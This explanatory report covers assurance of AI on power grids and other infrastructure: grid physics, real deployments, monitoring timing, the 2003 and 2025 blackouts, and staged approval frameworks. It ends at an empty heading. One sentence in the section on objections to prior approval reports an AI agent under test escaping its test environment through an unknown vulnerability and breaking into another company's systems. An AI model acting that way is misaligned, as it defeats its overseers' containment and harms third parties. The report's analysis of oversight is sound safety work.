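# Assuring AI That Acts on Power Grids and Other Physical Infrastructure: Approval, Limits, Monitoring and Recovery

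## How AI comes to influence a power grid

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems forecast demand, advise staff and in some places adjust equipment in power grids, factories, buildings and other physical infrastructure. A wrong output can damage equipment or cut off supply before anyone notices. Assurance means showing, with evidence, that such a system is acceptable for a stated use, and keeping it acceptable afterwards. It covers the system's authority and limits, and how people test and approve it, monitor it in service, and stop and restore it. Most of this work falls to the asset owner, the organisation that owns or runs the infrastructure, such as a utility or grid company.

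### What a grid has to do every second

Electricity is hard to store on a large scale, so supply and demand must be balanced continuously (Xinhua's *China Focus*, 2026). Frequency shows whether the balance holds. Most large generators are rotating machines, turning at speeds that produce alternating current at 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe and China. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus of supply raises it. A fall of less than 1 hertz is enough for automatic devices to start disconnecting customers to save the rest of the system.

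Voltage also has to stay within a band, usually 5 to 10% either side of its nominal value. It varies more by location than frequency does, and can sag at the far end of a long line while the frequency of the whole grid is normal. Lines and transformers have ratings that limit how much current they should carry, because current heats them. A hot line stretches and droops towards whatever is below it, and a hot transformer ages faster and may eventually fail.

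A grid must also survive the loss of any one major line, transformer or generator without overloading what remains. Engineers call this the N-1 rule. Two equal transformers that share a substation's load satisfy it only if either could carry the whole load alone.

Checking all this takes a great deal of computation. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load and some 1,250 generating units. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reports that ERCOT's present method for finding a secure and economical dispatch is slow enough to restrict the studies it can run in real time. According to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory told a US government summit in July 2026 that the American grid has roughly 50 million transformers and 7 million miles of wire, and that the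 plausible future scenarios can run into the billions. Operators evaluate only a handful of these scenarios, and much of AI's appeal to grid companies is the prospect of evaluating more.

### Control systems and the Purdue model

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as breakers, valves and generators. In a grid, the control-room operator is the person on shift who supervises the equipment and can intervene. The operator works through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects readings from substations every few seconds, displays them, and sends commands back to them.

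A protection relay measures current and voltage at one place. When the readings match a fault such as a short circuit, it signals a circuit breaker to open. It follows its own settings and acts without a command from the control room.

Engineers commonly describe these systems with the Purdue model, which sorts devices and networks into levels, from sensors at the bottom to office computers at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance dated 3 December 2025, uses the model to map AI applications. Nine agencies from seven countries issued it: the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the AI security centre of the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and the national cyber-security authorities of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary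 and does not change existing legal duties. Its acknowledgements name BP and five technology companies but no power company, and also mention unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations.

| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supply data for training models or spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance load or hold a known safe state |
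| 2: local supervision | SCADA and operator displays | Models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Archives of operating data, operational support systems | Maintenance prediction; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and enterprise IT | Language models and agents for workflow; analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

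The term AI covers several kinds of software in this setting. Utilities have long used statistical models, which fit a formula to past data. Machine-learning models find patterns in data without programmed rules, and they represent nonlinear relationships better than statistical models do. Large language models (LLMs) respond to instructions in ordinary language, and their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. An AI agent plans steps and carries them out through software tools.

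CISA and its partners place predictive machine learning mainly at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs mainly at levels 4 and 5, where they may process data exported from the OT network. This was a fair description of common practice in 2025, but it fits less well in several Chinese cities, where grid companies deployed large models in the dispatch centre itself during 2025 and 2026.

### Four routes from a model to the equipment

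An AI's influence on a power grid depends more on how its output is used than on the kind of model. An AI can produce a forecast used in scheduling, advise a control-room operator, send equipment a setpoint (a target value that a controller then holds), or act as an agent that changes the configuration of the network or its control systems. Only the last two require write authority, the technical ability to change a setting or send a command.

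Forecasting is the best-established way for AI to influence a power grid. ERCOT has built one tool that predicts how much energy the batteries on its system hold, in total and for each battery, and another that predicts the demand of large flexible loads, customers that can cut their consumption at short notice. Each tool forecasts two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, with an update every hour. The main forecast averages seven machine-learning models, and a separate deep-learning model covers some extreme weather. In China, the Yalong River Hydropower Development Company launched a platform in July 2026 for forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading across a 10-gigawatt base of hydro, wind and solar plants. A company official told Xinhua that the platform cut the time needed to forecast river inflow and plan operations from between one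 and two hours to about ten minutes, and raised inflow forecast accuracy by around 5%.

American utilities also use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026). Uneven or unauditable outputs limit wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

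A forecasting model can affect equipment without sending it commands. In Shenzhen, the grid company's dispatch model, Lingxi, predicts where and when lines or transformers will be heavily loaded. According to *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026), an anniversary report in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), a predicted overload immediately triggers a request to the city's virtual power plants, which pool many small resources, such as car chargers, air conditioning and batteries, so that the grid can call on them together. The virtual power plants' operators then work out how to deliver the requested change.

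The most vivid recent examples of AI influencing a power grid involve advice to operators. On 6 August 2026, the 24th hot day in a row in Hangzhou, rising demand threatened to put a heavy load on a 220-kilovolt substation. The shift leader typed the problem into an AI system named Guangqing, which returned a map of loading across the network and a plan for supplying part of the area by another path. *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* (张, 张 and 张, 2026) reports that operators base their dispatch orders on such plans, and that the shift leader estimated the saving over manual analysis at half an hour or more. That figure is the company's own, as are nearly all the performance figures for these deployments.

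In Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, a dispatch agent has been on trial since February 2026. It projects grid conditions up to 48 hours ahead. After a fault, it proposes several ways of rerouting supply and ranks them on factors such as the number of switches to operate and the resulting loading. A dispatcher told 李 (2026), in *雄安有个“电力智能管家”*, that every instruction must pass a safety-rule check, receive human confirmation and leave a full log. The developers call the system an agent, but it still influences the grid only by giving advice, because a person confirms each instruction.

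AI also influences operators by filtering what they see. Shenzhen's distribution dispatchers receive 20,000 to 30,000 alarm signals a day. Lingxi filters them first, and one dispatcher's daily load has dropped from an average of 750 signals to fewer than 50, 科技日报 reports. The model also reviews switching orders, the written sequences for operating breakers and other switches, in ten-odd seconds, compared with about half an hour for a person. This is probably a relief to the people on shift, but an alarm that the model wrongly discards may never reach anyone.

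Elsewhere, AI that advises operators is still moving from research into practice. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes tests of AI support for operators by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services in a control-centre facility at the laboratory. The support is intended for situations that include severe weather and cyber or physical attacks. ERCOT lists LLM support for real-time decisions as a possibility, not a current use.

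AI sends setpoints directly to equipment more often at the edges of the grid than at its centre. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes two applications that have come online in recent years. One adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, and the other moves consumption to cheaper hours. In RAND's model of a very cold week in Europe, the heating and cooling application more than doubled energy reserves and lowered average costs by around 10%. Shifting consumption also improved reserves but had little effect on prices. Factories have similar tools. China Daily's *AI helps boost energy sector's smart shift* (2026) describes a plant manager who typed a request to prioritise production and charge the batteries while morning power was cheap, and received a complete schedule within seconds.

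A supervisor at a State Grid company in Sichuan told Xinhua of a plan for AI to schedule when electric cars charge and discharge once they join virtual power plants, within the range and battery level that each owner chooses. In Germany, NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability* reports that the utility Stadtwerk am See and its research partners built prototype AI controllers for low-voltage grids and tested them in simulation with data from an industrial estate. One obstacle they met was that many German distribution companies know little about the state of individual lines, so a controller would lack measurements it needs to act well. The nine agencies urge caution with any AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

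Agents that reconfigure a live grid are the rarest kind of grid AI. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Smart Grids*, a review from January 2026, reserves the term agentic for systems that keep goals and a memory of past states, observe the grid, plan and execute several steps, and learn from the results. It finds that most AI in power systems only forecasts or classifies, while conventional controllers make the final decisions. The US Department of Energy is funding work on agentic systems, including an award to the Electric Power Research Institute for an agentic engine for distribution grids. *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* (朱, 2026) reports that a Chinese research team has proposed a framework for LLM dispatch agents. Under the framework, the agents would start with narrow assistance and expand in stages under human supervision, with N-1 checks and equipment limits built in.

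Shenzhen's grid is the closest operating example of this route. In 2026 Lingxi became part of the grid's self-healing strategy, in which the network isolates a fault and restores supply by another path. Successful restorations on 10-kilovolt equipment now take 1.5 minutes on average. 科技日报 does not specify which of these decisions the model makes and which conventional automation makes. Automatic switching does not need AI, so the two are easy to confuse. Dubai's utility, for example, is introducing a system that isolates a faulty feeder (a line supplying a local area) and moves the other customers to neighbouring lines. WAM's *迪拜水电局采用先进智能系统提升配电网络可靠性* (2026) calls this system intelligent but does not describe anything that learns from data.

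The deployments of 2025 and 2026 show that AI is in regular use for forecasts and advice. Direct control by AI is mostly confined to buildings and other customer equipment, and network reconfiguration by AI is at an early stage. AI's effects can still spread beyond the organisation that installed it. In thousands of simulations of a working grid, RAND researchers found that overall performance began to decline as they gave AI to more of the grid operators. Operators without AI struggled to interpret the unexpected actions of those with it.

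### How much time each action leaves

How soon a bad output takes effect largely determines whether a person can catch it. The faster rows below give typical engineering values, which vary between grids.

| Time scale | What happens | Room for human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of milliseconds | A protection relay detects a short circuit and a breaker opens | None; engineers choose the settings beforehand |
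| About 1 to 30 seconds | Generators and batteries respond automatically to a change in frequency | None during the event |
| Every few seconds | SCADA refreshes its readings; a central computer adjusts generator output | The operator watches and can override |
| 1 to 2 minutes | Automatic restoration around a fault (1.5 minutes on average in Shenzhen, per 科技日报) | Very little |
| 5 minutes | A new round of dispatch instructions or battery setpoints | Enough for an occasional check, not for every value |
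| Minutes to hours | A moderate overload heats a transformer; operators study and reroute supply | Good, if someone notices |
| 2 hours ahead, in 5-minute steps | ERCOT's short-term forecasts of batteries and large loads | Good |
| A day ahead, in hourly steps | Scheduling of plants, storage and reserves | Ample |

AI forecasts mostly belong in the lower rows of the table, where staff have time to compare them with another forecast or with yesterday's demand. Relays act too fast for staff to check, so any AI working at that speed would have to be right, or harmless when wrong, from the moment it entered service.

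### A battery example

This report uses an invented substation as a running example. In it, one transformer rated at 30 MW supplies a district. Manufacturers actually rate transformers in megavolt-amperes, which account for all the current the transformer carries, whether or not it does useful work. The power factor is the ratio of useful power to that total. The example assumes a power factor of 1, so the two units are equivalent and the rating can be given in megawatts.

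Behind the transformer stand batteries that can charge or discharge at up to 10 MW in total. Every five minutes an AI sends them a setpoint. Its purpose is to charge when power is cheap and discharge when it is expensive. On a typical evening the district draws 26 MW. If the batteries discharge at full power they cover part of that demand, and the transformer carries only 16 MW. If they charge at full power, they add to it:

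26 MW + 10 MW = 36 MW, and 36 ÷ 30 = 1.2, or 120% of the rating.

An AI could issue that command without any fault in its software. Prices reflect conditions across a region, so on a windy evening power may be cheap when this district's demand peaks. The price does not reflect the local transformer's limit. That evening, the transformer has at most 4 MW of spare capacity, before any allowance for error.

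The overload would also not be obvious. Engineers normally set overcurrent relays well above a transformer's rating so that brief peaks do not cause needless outages, so a relay may not trip at 120% of the rating. The batteries would operate exactly as instructed while the transformer got hotter over minutes or hours.

AI can also overload the transformer through the other routes. If the AI only forecasts demand and predicts 18 MW for the evening, a conventional program could schedule 10 MW of charging for an expected total of 28 MW, when the actual total will be 36 MW. An operator who accepts the AI's recommendation to charge at full power causes the same overload. An agent with authority over switches could overload the transformer even with the batteries idle, by connecting a neighbouring feeder with 6 MW of demand and bringing the total to 32 MW.

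In the setpoint version, the AI issues 288 instructions a day. A control-room operator who also has to watch the whole network cannot assess each one before it takes effect.

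## Why monitoring alone is not enough

If nobody can assess 288 instructions a day in advance, the asset owner could let the AI act, watch the results and step in when something looks wrong. This is reasonable for some equipment, but on other equipment the damage would be complete before anyone had read the first alarm. The alternative is pre-operational assurance, the evidence and checks required before an AI system may influence live equipment. It relies on a release gate, a decision point at which the AI receives write authority only after the people responsible have accepted the stated evidence.

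### The timing condition

Monitoring can prevent harm only if someone, or some device, can notice a problem, choose a response and carry it out before the harm occurs:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The time available to intervene starts running when the bad command takes effect. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* applies the same condition to robots and vehicles, and adds that a nominal supervisor offers little protection if intervening is practically impossible.

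In the battery example, suppose a monitoring program compares the transformer's load with its rating every five minutes. In the worst case, the AI's command to charge at full power takes effect just after a check, and five minutes pass before the next one. The operator then needs three minutes to determine that the batteries are the cause, rather than a faulty sensor or a switching error, and four minutes to take control of them and stop the charging.

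5 + 3 + 4 = 12 minutes

Faster readings, such as SCADA data that arrives every few seconds, would almost eliminate the first five minutes, but diagnosis and intervention would still take seven minutes.

Whether 12 minutes is fast enough depends on the physical process. The measured times in the table come from *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on the 2003 North American blackout, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), which summarises the official report on the 2025 Iberian blackout. The other times are typical engineering values.

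| Process | Time to harm | Is 12 minutes fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer at 120% of its rating | Minutes to hours | Usually |
| Dale–West Canton line, Ohio, 2003, at 160 to 180% of its rating | About 23 minutes | Yes, with 11 minutes to spare |
| Iberian grid, 2025, from the first large loss of generation to the loss of the last link with France | 27 seconds | No |
| Sammis–Star line, Ohio, 2003, above 120% of its rating | 2 seconds | No |
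| Relay trip on a short circuit | Tens of milliseconds | No |

The transformer's tolerance depends on its starting temperature, the weather and its cooling. An operator who stops the charging after 12 minutes would probably prevent a failure, but the extra heat would already have aged the transformer.

The Sammis–Star line was at about the same percentage of its rating as the transformer in the example, yet a relay disconnected it two seconds after the neighbouring Dale–West Canton line failed. This type of relay detects short circuits by dividing voltage by current. Voltage had fallen and current was abnormally high, so the result looked like a short circuit when there was none. The size of an overload therefore does not reliably indicate how much time remains.

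In Spain, voltages began to rise at 12:32:00, and the last link with France disconnected 84 seconds later. A program that takes a reading every five minutes would have a 28% chance (84 ÷ 300) of taking one in that time.

### Whether the action can be undone

A fast response is of little use if nobody can reverse what the AI did. Stopping the batteries removes their 10 MW from the transformer almost at once, but a blackout is much harder to reverse. The Iberian grid collapsed in under 90 seconds, and Spain's transmission system took more than 15 hours to restore fully. Power Magazine reports that several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed, and those regions had to wait for supply from their neighbours.

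Some actions can be reversed, but not in the time available. Half an hour before the Iberian collapse, the grid went through two episodes of oscillation, in which power swung back and forth across the network. Voltage was low during these episodes, so operators disconnected shunt reactors, devices that pull voltage down. Minutes later voltage was too high and operators needed to reconnect the reactors, which is a routine manual operation, but they didn't have time.

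Correcting a problem can also be risky. In 2003 the control-room operators at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the blackout began, discussed fully restarting their failing control software. They decided against it because the restart would have left them with even less information while the grid was in a precarious state. The other remedy was to disconnect some of the demand, but the amount they would have had to disconnect grew rapidly as more lines failed.

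DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, concludes that the evidence needed to trust an AI agent should grow with what the agent can change and how hard the change is to undo. He writes about scientific computing, where a bad change may ruin a simulation, but the rule applies at least as well to a substation.

### The 2003 blackout: plenty of time, but no warning

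The 2003 and 2025 blackouts are evidence about how grids fail and how well people monitor them. Neither is evidence of an AI failure.

FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003. The rest of the control system kept collecting valid readings. Nothing was set up to warn the operators that the alarms had failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was in order. When a neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because it did not match his screens.

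Two servers had failed by 14:54, and each had automatically paged the computer support staff. They restarted the first server at 15:08, saw that every expected process was running, and concluded they had fixed the problem. But the alarm software was still frozen, and they had not asked the control room whether alarms were arriving.

A second layer of monitoring failed on the same afternoon. The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO, had software that estimated the state of the wider network every five minutes. An analyst switched off the automatic runs while correcting a data error, forgot to switch them back on, and went to lunch. After colleagues noticed, a second data error stopped the software from reaching a solution. The software was fully working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

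Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's major lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, though none was carrying more than its emergency rating. The cascade began an hour after the first line failed, five times as long as the 12-minute response in the battery example. But FirstEnergy's operators did not accept that their system might be in danger until about 15:42, which left 24 minutes before the cascade. The usual remedy for an overloaded line, rescheduling power transfers between companies, takes 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect.

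Disconnecting customers would have been quicker. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed could have averted the blackout, though it cautions elsewhere that by 15:46 even this may have been too late. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for disconnecting customers, and its operators did not try to do it manually.

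If a monitor fails silently, there is therefore no upper limit on how long a problem can go undetected. A simple check before operation could have exposed this weakness by stopping the alarm software on purpose to see whether anyone in the control room found out. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American grid reliability body NERC, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and attributes the blackout to decisions and omissions that the organisations could have corrected before that day.

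### The 2025 blackout: no time to intervene

In Spain and Portugal, the operators knew about the earlier oscillations and had dealt with them, but they had almost no time to deal with what followed. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission system operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which identified many interacting causes.

The main problem was rising voltage. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that does no useful work but affects voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output. When large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW after 12:32, they also absorbed less reactive power, and voltage rose. Equipment then began to disconnect as protection against the high voltage. These disconnections further reduced the absorption of reactive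 power and pushed voltage up more.

ENTSO-E's briefing on the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists three large losses totalling 2,010 MW in about 20 seconds: 355 MW around Granada at 12:32:57, 727 MW around Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. At 12:32 operators had connected about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity and could not connect the rest quickly enough.

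The automatic defences that disconnect customers when frequency falls were fast enough to act, activated as designed and met the applicable requirements. They could not stop the cascade because it was driven by high voltage.

With so little time, the outcome depended on choices people had made long before. Some plants had protection set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Spain also let its 400-kilovolt network run at up to 435 kilovolts, the same voltage at which some generators were allowed to disconnect. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* argues that the conditions were challenging but should not have been unexpected or unmanageable. Better monitoring on the day would have shown operators the rising voltage but would not have given them time to check the settings of hundreds of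 plants.

### Did AI contribute to the Iberian blackout?

*Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Iberian blackout as its main example of an AI reliability failure in energy. It describes the Iberian grid as having extensive AI integration and says that AI systems for forecasting and stability support "failed to provide early warning".

The evidence for this is weak. The paper does not name an AI system, its operator or a warning the system should have given. Its account of the event cites an article on the blackout's effects on Portugal's health service, an Egyptian engineering article and a market research note, but not the official investigation. It also gives the trigger as a loss of about 15 gigawatts within five seconds. Carbon Brief's *What we do* (2025) reported that figure two days after the event, but noted that the trigger was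 still uncertain. The official sequence begins with a loss of 355 megawatts, and the losses then grow.

ENTSO-E's published summary and briefing give no reason to think that AI caused the collapse or that a working AI would have prevented it, though Spanish companies may well have used AI for forecasting that day. A warning at the first large disconnection would have given operators 22 seconds before Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe.

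### Objections to approval first

Many specialists doubt that approval before operation deserves so much weight. They prefer continuous assurance, in which the asset owner keeps testing the system and updating the evidence as long as it runs.

They also argue that tests cannot cover rare or new conditions. These conditions matter most because one rare failure can outweigh the gains from years of good performance. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the driverless-car company Waymo, which issued a recall over software that could make its cars pass stopped school buses. Limits set in advance can also fail to cover such conditions. DeBardeleben recounts how, in July 2026, an AI agent under test at OpenAI escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Iberian grid's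 defences had met every requirement, but those requirements did not cover the kind of collapse that occurred.

Supporters of prior approval must concede that no tests can prove an AI will be safe in conditions nobody has thought of. But monitoring also gives little protection against new conditions that develop within seconds, and many failures that look new include ordinary ones. The Iberian blackout was the first of its kind, yet its causes included protection settings that an engineer could have checked against the rules beforehand. The expert panel also noted that the blackout's root causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe.

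A second objection is that approval becomes outdated. DNV's *AssuranceOps* argues this about AI in particular, because developers often retrain models and the data those models receive changes. DNV, which publishes its own recommended practice for AI assurance, argues that testing before deployment rarely satisfies the people accountable for safety. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. DNV warns that it soon stops describing the real system if staff update it only occasionally.

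An approved limit can become unsafe even if nobody changes the AI. Suppose a transformer rated at 30 MW carries 26 MW on a typical evening, so the asset owner approves charging at up to 4 MW. If new housing then raises evening demand to 28 MW, the AI can load the transformer to 32 MW, or 107% of its rating, without exceeding its approved limit. Something similar had happened to the Sammis–Star line by 2003. FirstEnergy rated it at 1,310 megavolt-amperes for normal use, while its neighbours and the regional coordinators used 950. The investigators could not establish when the ratings had diverged or why nobody had told the others.

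Approval should cover stated conditions and be reopened when those conditions change. This requires monitoring for drift, which is a loss of accuracy or safety as conditions move away from those the model was trained and tested on. In the DNV and Stanford Law School versions of continuous assurance, later checks add to the initial one rather than replace it. DNV still wants evidence that a system is acceptable at deployment, and Stanford Law School calls for new tests and a documented decision after each material change.

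The objection about delay is harder to answer, because existing practice is not safe either and approval postpones whatever improvement the AI would bring. Human operators missed repeated warnings in 2003. In 2025, manual switching was too slow for the event, and the expert panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors. DeBardeleben, who argues for strict controls on AI, accepts that people fail constantly and that many AI systems will outperform many people.

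The Iberian recommendation supports faster automation, but that need not involve AI. A conventional controller can switch a reactor when voltage crosses a threshold. Still, delaying the AI can lose money. Suppose the batteries would earn $10,000 a month and replacing the transformer would cost $2 million. A six-month approval would forgo $60,000, so on money alone it is worthwhile if it has more than a 3% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise destroy the transformer (60,000 ÷ 2,000,000). These amounts are invented, and different ones would change the 3% figure. If the AI's main benefit were fewer blackouts, a long approval could do more harm than it prevented.

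DeBardeleben argues that legal liability is not enough to make companies strike this balance well, because it applies only after a failure. Liability can make a company more careful, but the company still needs a safeguard that stops a bad command when it is issued, and must put it in place before handing over control.

### Staged approval

Staged approval reduces the harm from delay while keeping the release gate. The asset owner first lets the AI advise, then gives it limited control, and widens its authority as evidence accumulates. Dai and colleagues propose that autonomy should expand only when each aspect of assurance has a measurable signal, a response chosen in advance and a named person to handle problems. Their paper is conceptual and does not test the scheme on a working grid. The Chinese framework for LLM dispatch agents takes the same approach.

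For the batteries, a first stage might cap charging at 2 MW. On a typical evening the transformer would then carry at most 28 MW, or 93% of its rating, whatever the AI commanded. If a separate device enforced the cap, the asset owner could allow this stage on fairly modest evidence and learn from real operation while the case for 10 MW was still incomplete.

Some kinds of authority cannot be granted in small steps. An agent that can connect a neighbouring feeder either closes the switch or does not, so its first wrong decision may have its full effect. An uneventful trial period also provides little evidence about how the agent would perform in a heatwave or a cascading failure. Those who favour early operation can reasonably ask for live experience where errors are small, slow to cause harm and easy to reverse, but when an agent acts as fast as a relay, the evidence has to come before live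 operation.

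## Deciding how much authority the AI gets

Before setting the first cap on the batteries under staged approval, the asset owner has to decide whether the AI should only advise, act with permission or act alone. A sound procedure is to list the AI and everything that relies on it, ask whether a simpler method would do the job, trace the worst credible physical consequence, and only then assign authority.

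### The inventory and the simpler alternative

CISA and its partners advise owners to keep an inventory of AI components and any other components that rely on them. The dependent components are easy to miss. For example, a scheduling program might turn a load forecaster's output into battery setpoints overnight. The forecaster is then one step away from the equipment, though it may look harmless on a list of software. The inventory should trace each AI output until it reaches a person who makes a decision or a device that acts.

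Suppliers also build AI into OT devices, so an owner may have AI it never chose. CISA recommends asking suppliers for a list of software components that shows how they have embedded AI and where the models run. The contract should also state when the owner can turn AI features off.

The next step is to consider whether an established method meets the need, which CISA advises before any more complex AI project. For the batteries, one does exist. A conventional program could measure the district's demand, subtract it and a 1 MW margin from the transformer's rating, and charge with what remains whenever power is cheap:

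30 MW − 26 MW − 1 MW = 3 MW

An AI would have to do better than this program, perhaps by predicting that power will be cheaper at 3 a.m. and waiting until then. If it earns only slightly more, the owner has taken on extra testing, monitoring and retraining for very little gain.

### Tracing the worst credible consequence

The owner should assume that the AI will issue the worst command its access permits, at the worst realistic moment. For the batteries, that means charging at full power during the evening peak, which loads the transformer to 36 MW. The AI's average error is the wrong measure because a single bad evening can cause harm.

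Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has developed a method for grid operators called COGNITO. Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, set out its five steps:

1. Rate how well the organisation performs the task today and describe the problem to solve.
2. Match the problem to an entry in a catalogue of AI uses. Each entry has a consequence level (low, moderate, high or highest) and a readiness level (ready now, emerging or future state).
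3. Assess risk management first, then data and infrastructure, funding, staff, regulation and objectives.
4. Describe the planned system in detail and decide whether to build it, buy it or work with a partner.
5. Choose the engineering, operational and governance controls.

An owner can stop after the risk assessment in step 3. The web version of Idaho National Laboratory's *AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool* produces a report at that point to support a go or no-go decision.

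In the risk assessment, staff score nine kinds of harm from 0 to 5: lost service, outage duration, safety, equipment damage, privacy, lost data, cost, reliability statistics and reputation. A total of up to 15 means low risk, 16 to 30 medium and 31 to 45 high. For batteries with the full 10 MW of authority, plausible scores might be 4 for lost service, 4 for outage duration, 2 for safety, 5 for equipment damage, 3 each for cost, reliability statistics and reputation, and 0 for the other two:

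4 + 4 + 2 + 5 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 24, or medium risk

If the scores are added, an AI that could kill a line worker but do no other harm would score 5 for safety and 5 in total, which counts as low risk. It is safer to let the worst single category set the level and to use the total only for comparing projects.

The catalogue rates the dispatch of batteries and other small energy resources as high consequence, although this example scores medium. The two ratings can differ because the catalogue covers a type of use and the score covers one installation. When they do, owners should probably plan for the higher level until they can explain the difference.

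Jones and colleagues also ask which decisions the AI will make, which will stay with people, when the AI should stop and alert someone, and what happens if it fails completely. It can fail by being unavailable, wrong or too slow. For the batteries, the result of a complete failure depends on what they do when setpoints stop arriving, not on the model. If they go idle, the failure costs some revenue, but if they keep following the last setpoint, and that was 10 MW of charging, the overload continues.

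### Matching authority to the consequence

Four factors then determine how much authority the AI gets. The severity of the possible harm determines how much evidence the owner needs. Reversibility determines whether the owner can safely learn from mistakes in live operation. Speed determines whether a person can take part in the decision, and write authority determines whether the AI can cause the harm on its own.

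Human approval is often too slow. For a severe action that takes effect within seconds, the choice is between conventional automation and an AI backed by very strong evidence.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund, is developing *SAFERai*, a risk framework with four levels of autonomy: advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use. Safeguards become stronger as the AI's potential consequences, system access, write authority and operational reach increase. EPRI has not published fuller definitions of the levels, and it plans to release the complete toolkit in 2028.

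The names alone are ambiguous. "Supervised action" could mean that a person approves each command, or that a person watches and can intervene. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) separates these cases in its four modes of human oversight. The last column of the table is an interpretation of how those modes match EPRI's levels.

| Oversight mode | What people do | Where Sharma and Pursiainen would use it | Closest EPRI level |
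|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Restoring service and reconfiguring networks | Advisory, or supervised action |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and override if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady operation | Guarded autonomy |
| Human out of the loop | Take no routine part | Balancing load within milliseconds, or stopping a cascade | Exceptional autonomous use |
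| Human in command | Set the goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery | All four |

Sharma and Pursiainen expect one organisation to use several modes at once and to switch between them. They support their proposals with argument rather than a trial. Their rule for restoration looks too strict for simple faults, which automatic switching already handles on some grids. Human approval makes more sense after a large blackout, when each step is slower and a mistake can undo hours of work.

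### Three systems classified

| | Battery controller | Load forecaster | Language-model agent that investigates faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible consequence | Overloaded transformer fails and the district loses supply | A low forecast leads a scheduler to the same overload | An operator re-energises a line while a crew is working on it |
| Can anyone undo it? | The command, yes; the heat damage, no | Yes, until the schedule takes effect | No |
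| Time to catch an error | Minutes to hours | Hours to a day | Minutes, often under pressure |
| Write authority | Yes, for 288 setpoints a day | None | None needed |
| COGNITO consequence level | High | Moderate | High for locating faults |
| Suitable authority | Guarded autonomy under a cap | Advisory | Advisory, with read-only access |

The battery controller's classification depends largely on its charging cap. With charging capped at 2 MW, the AI's worst mistake on a typical evening is to buy power at a bad time. The owner is therefore approving the AI and its cap together. If no separate device enforces the cap, the AI should only advise.

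Jones and colleagues rate forecasting as moderate because staff usually have several chances to review a forecast before it affects the grid. This reasoning fails if a program uses each new forecast to set the batteries every five minutes. The forecasting system then needs the same classification as the controller it feeds, even though it has no write authority of its own.

The fault agent can read alarms and relay records, rank the likely causes and draft a switching order. It should not decide that a line is safe to work on. COGNITO assigns a high consequence level to AI that locates faults because a wrong location sends crews to the wrong place and prolongs the outage. In areas prone to wildfire, a wrong location may also leave a dangerous line energised. The owner should check every account and tool the agent can use, since an agent that uses an engineer's login to read relay records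 may also be able to change relay settings.

COGNITO is less helpful on language models that recommend actions to control rooms during complex events. The catalogue puts them at the highest level, in the same entry as fully autonomous control, citing a lack of human oversight. That reason does not apply to advice that an operator can refuse. The entry also describes the technology as a future prospect without significant deployments, although by August 2026 operators in Hangzhou were basing dispatch orders on plans from an AI system.

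### Language models and safety decisions

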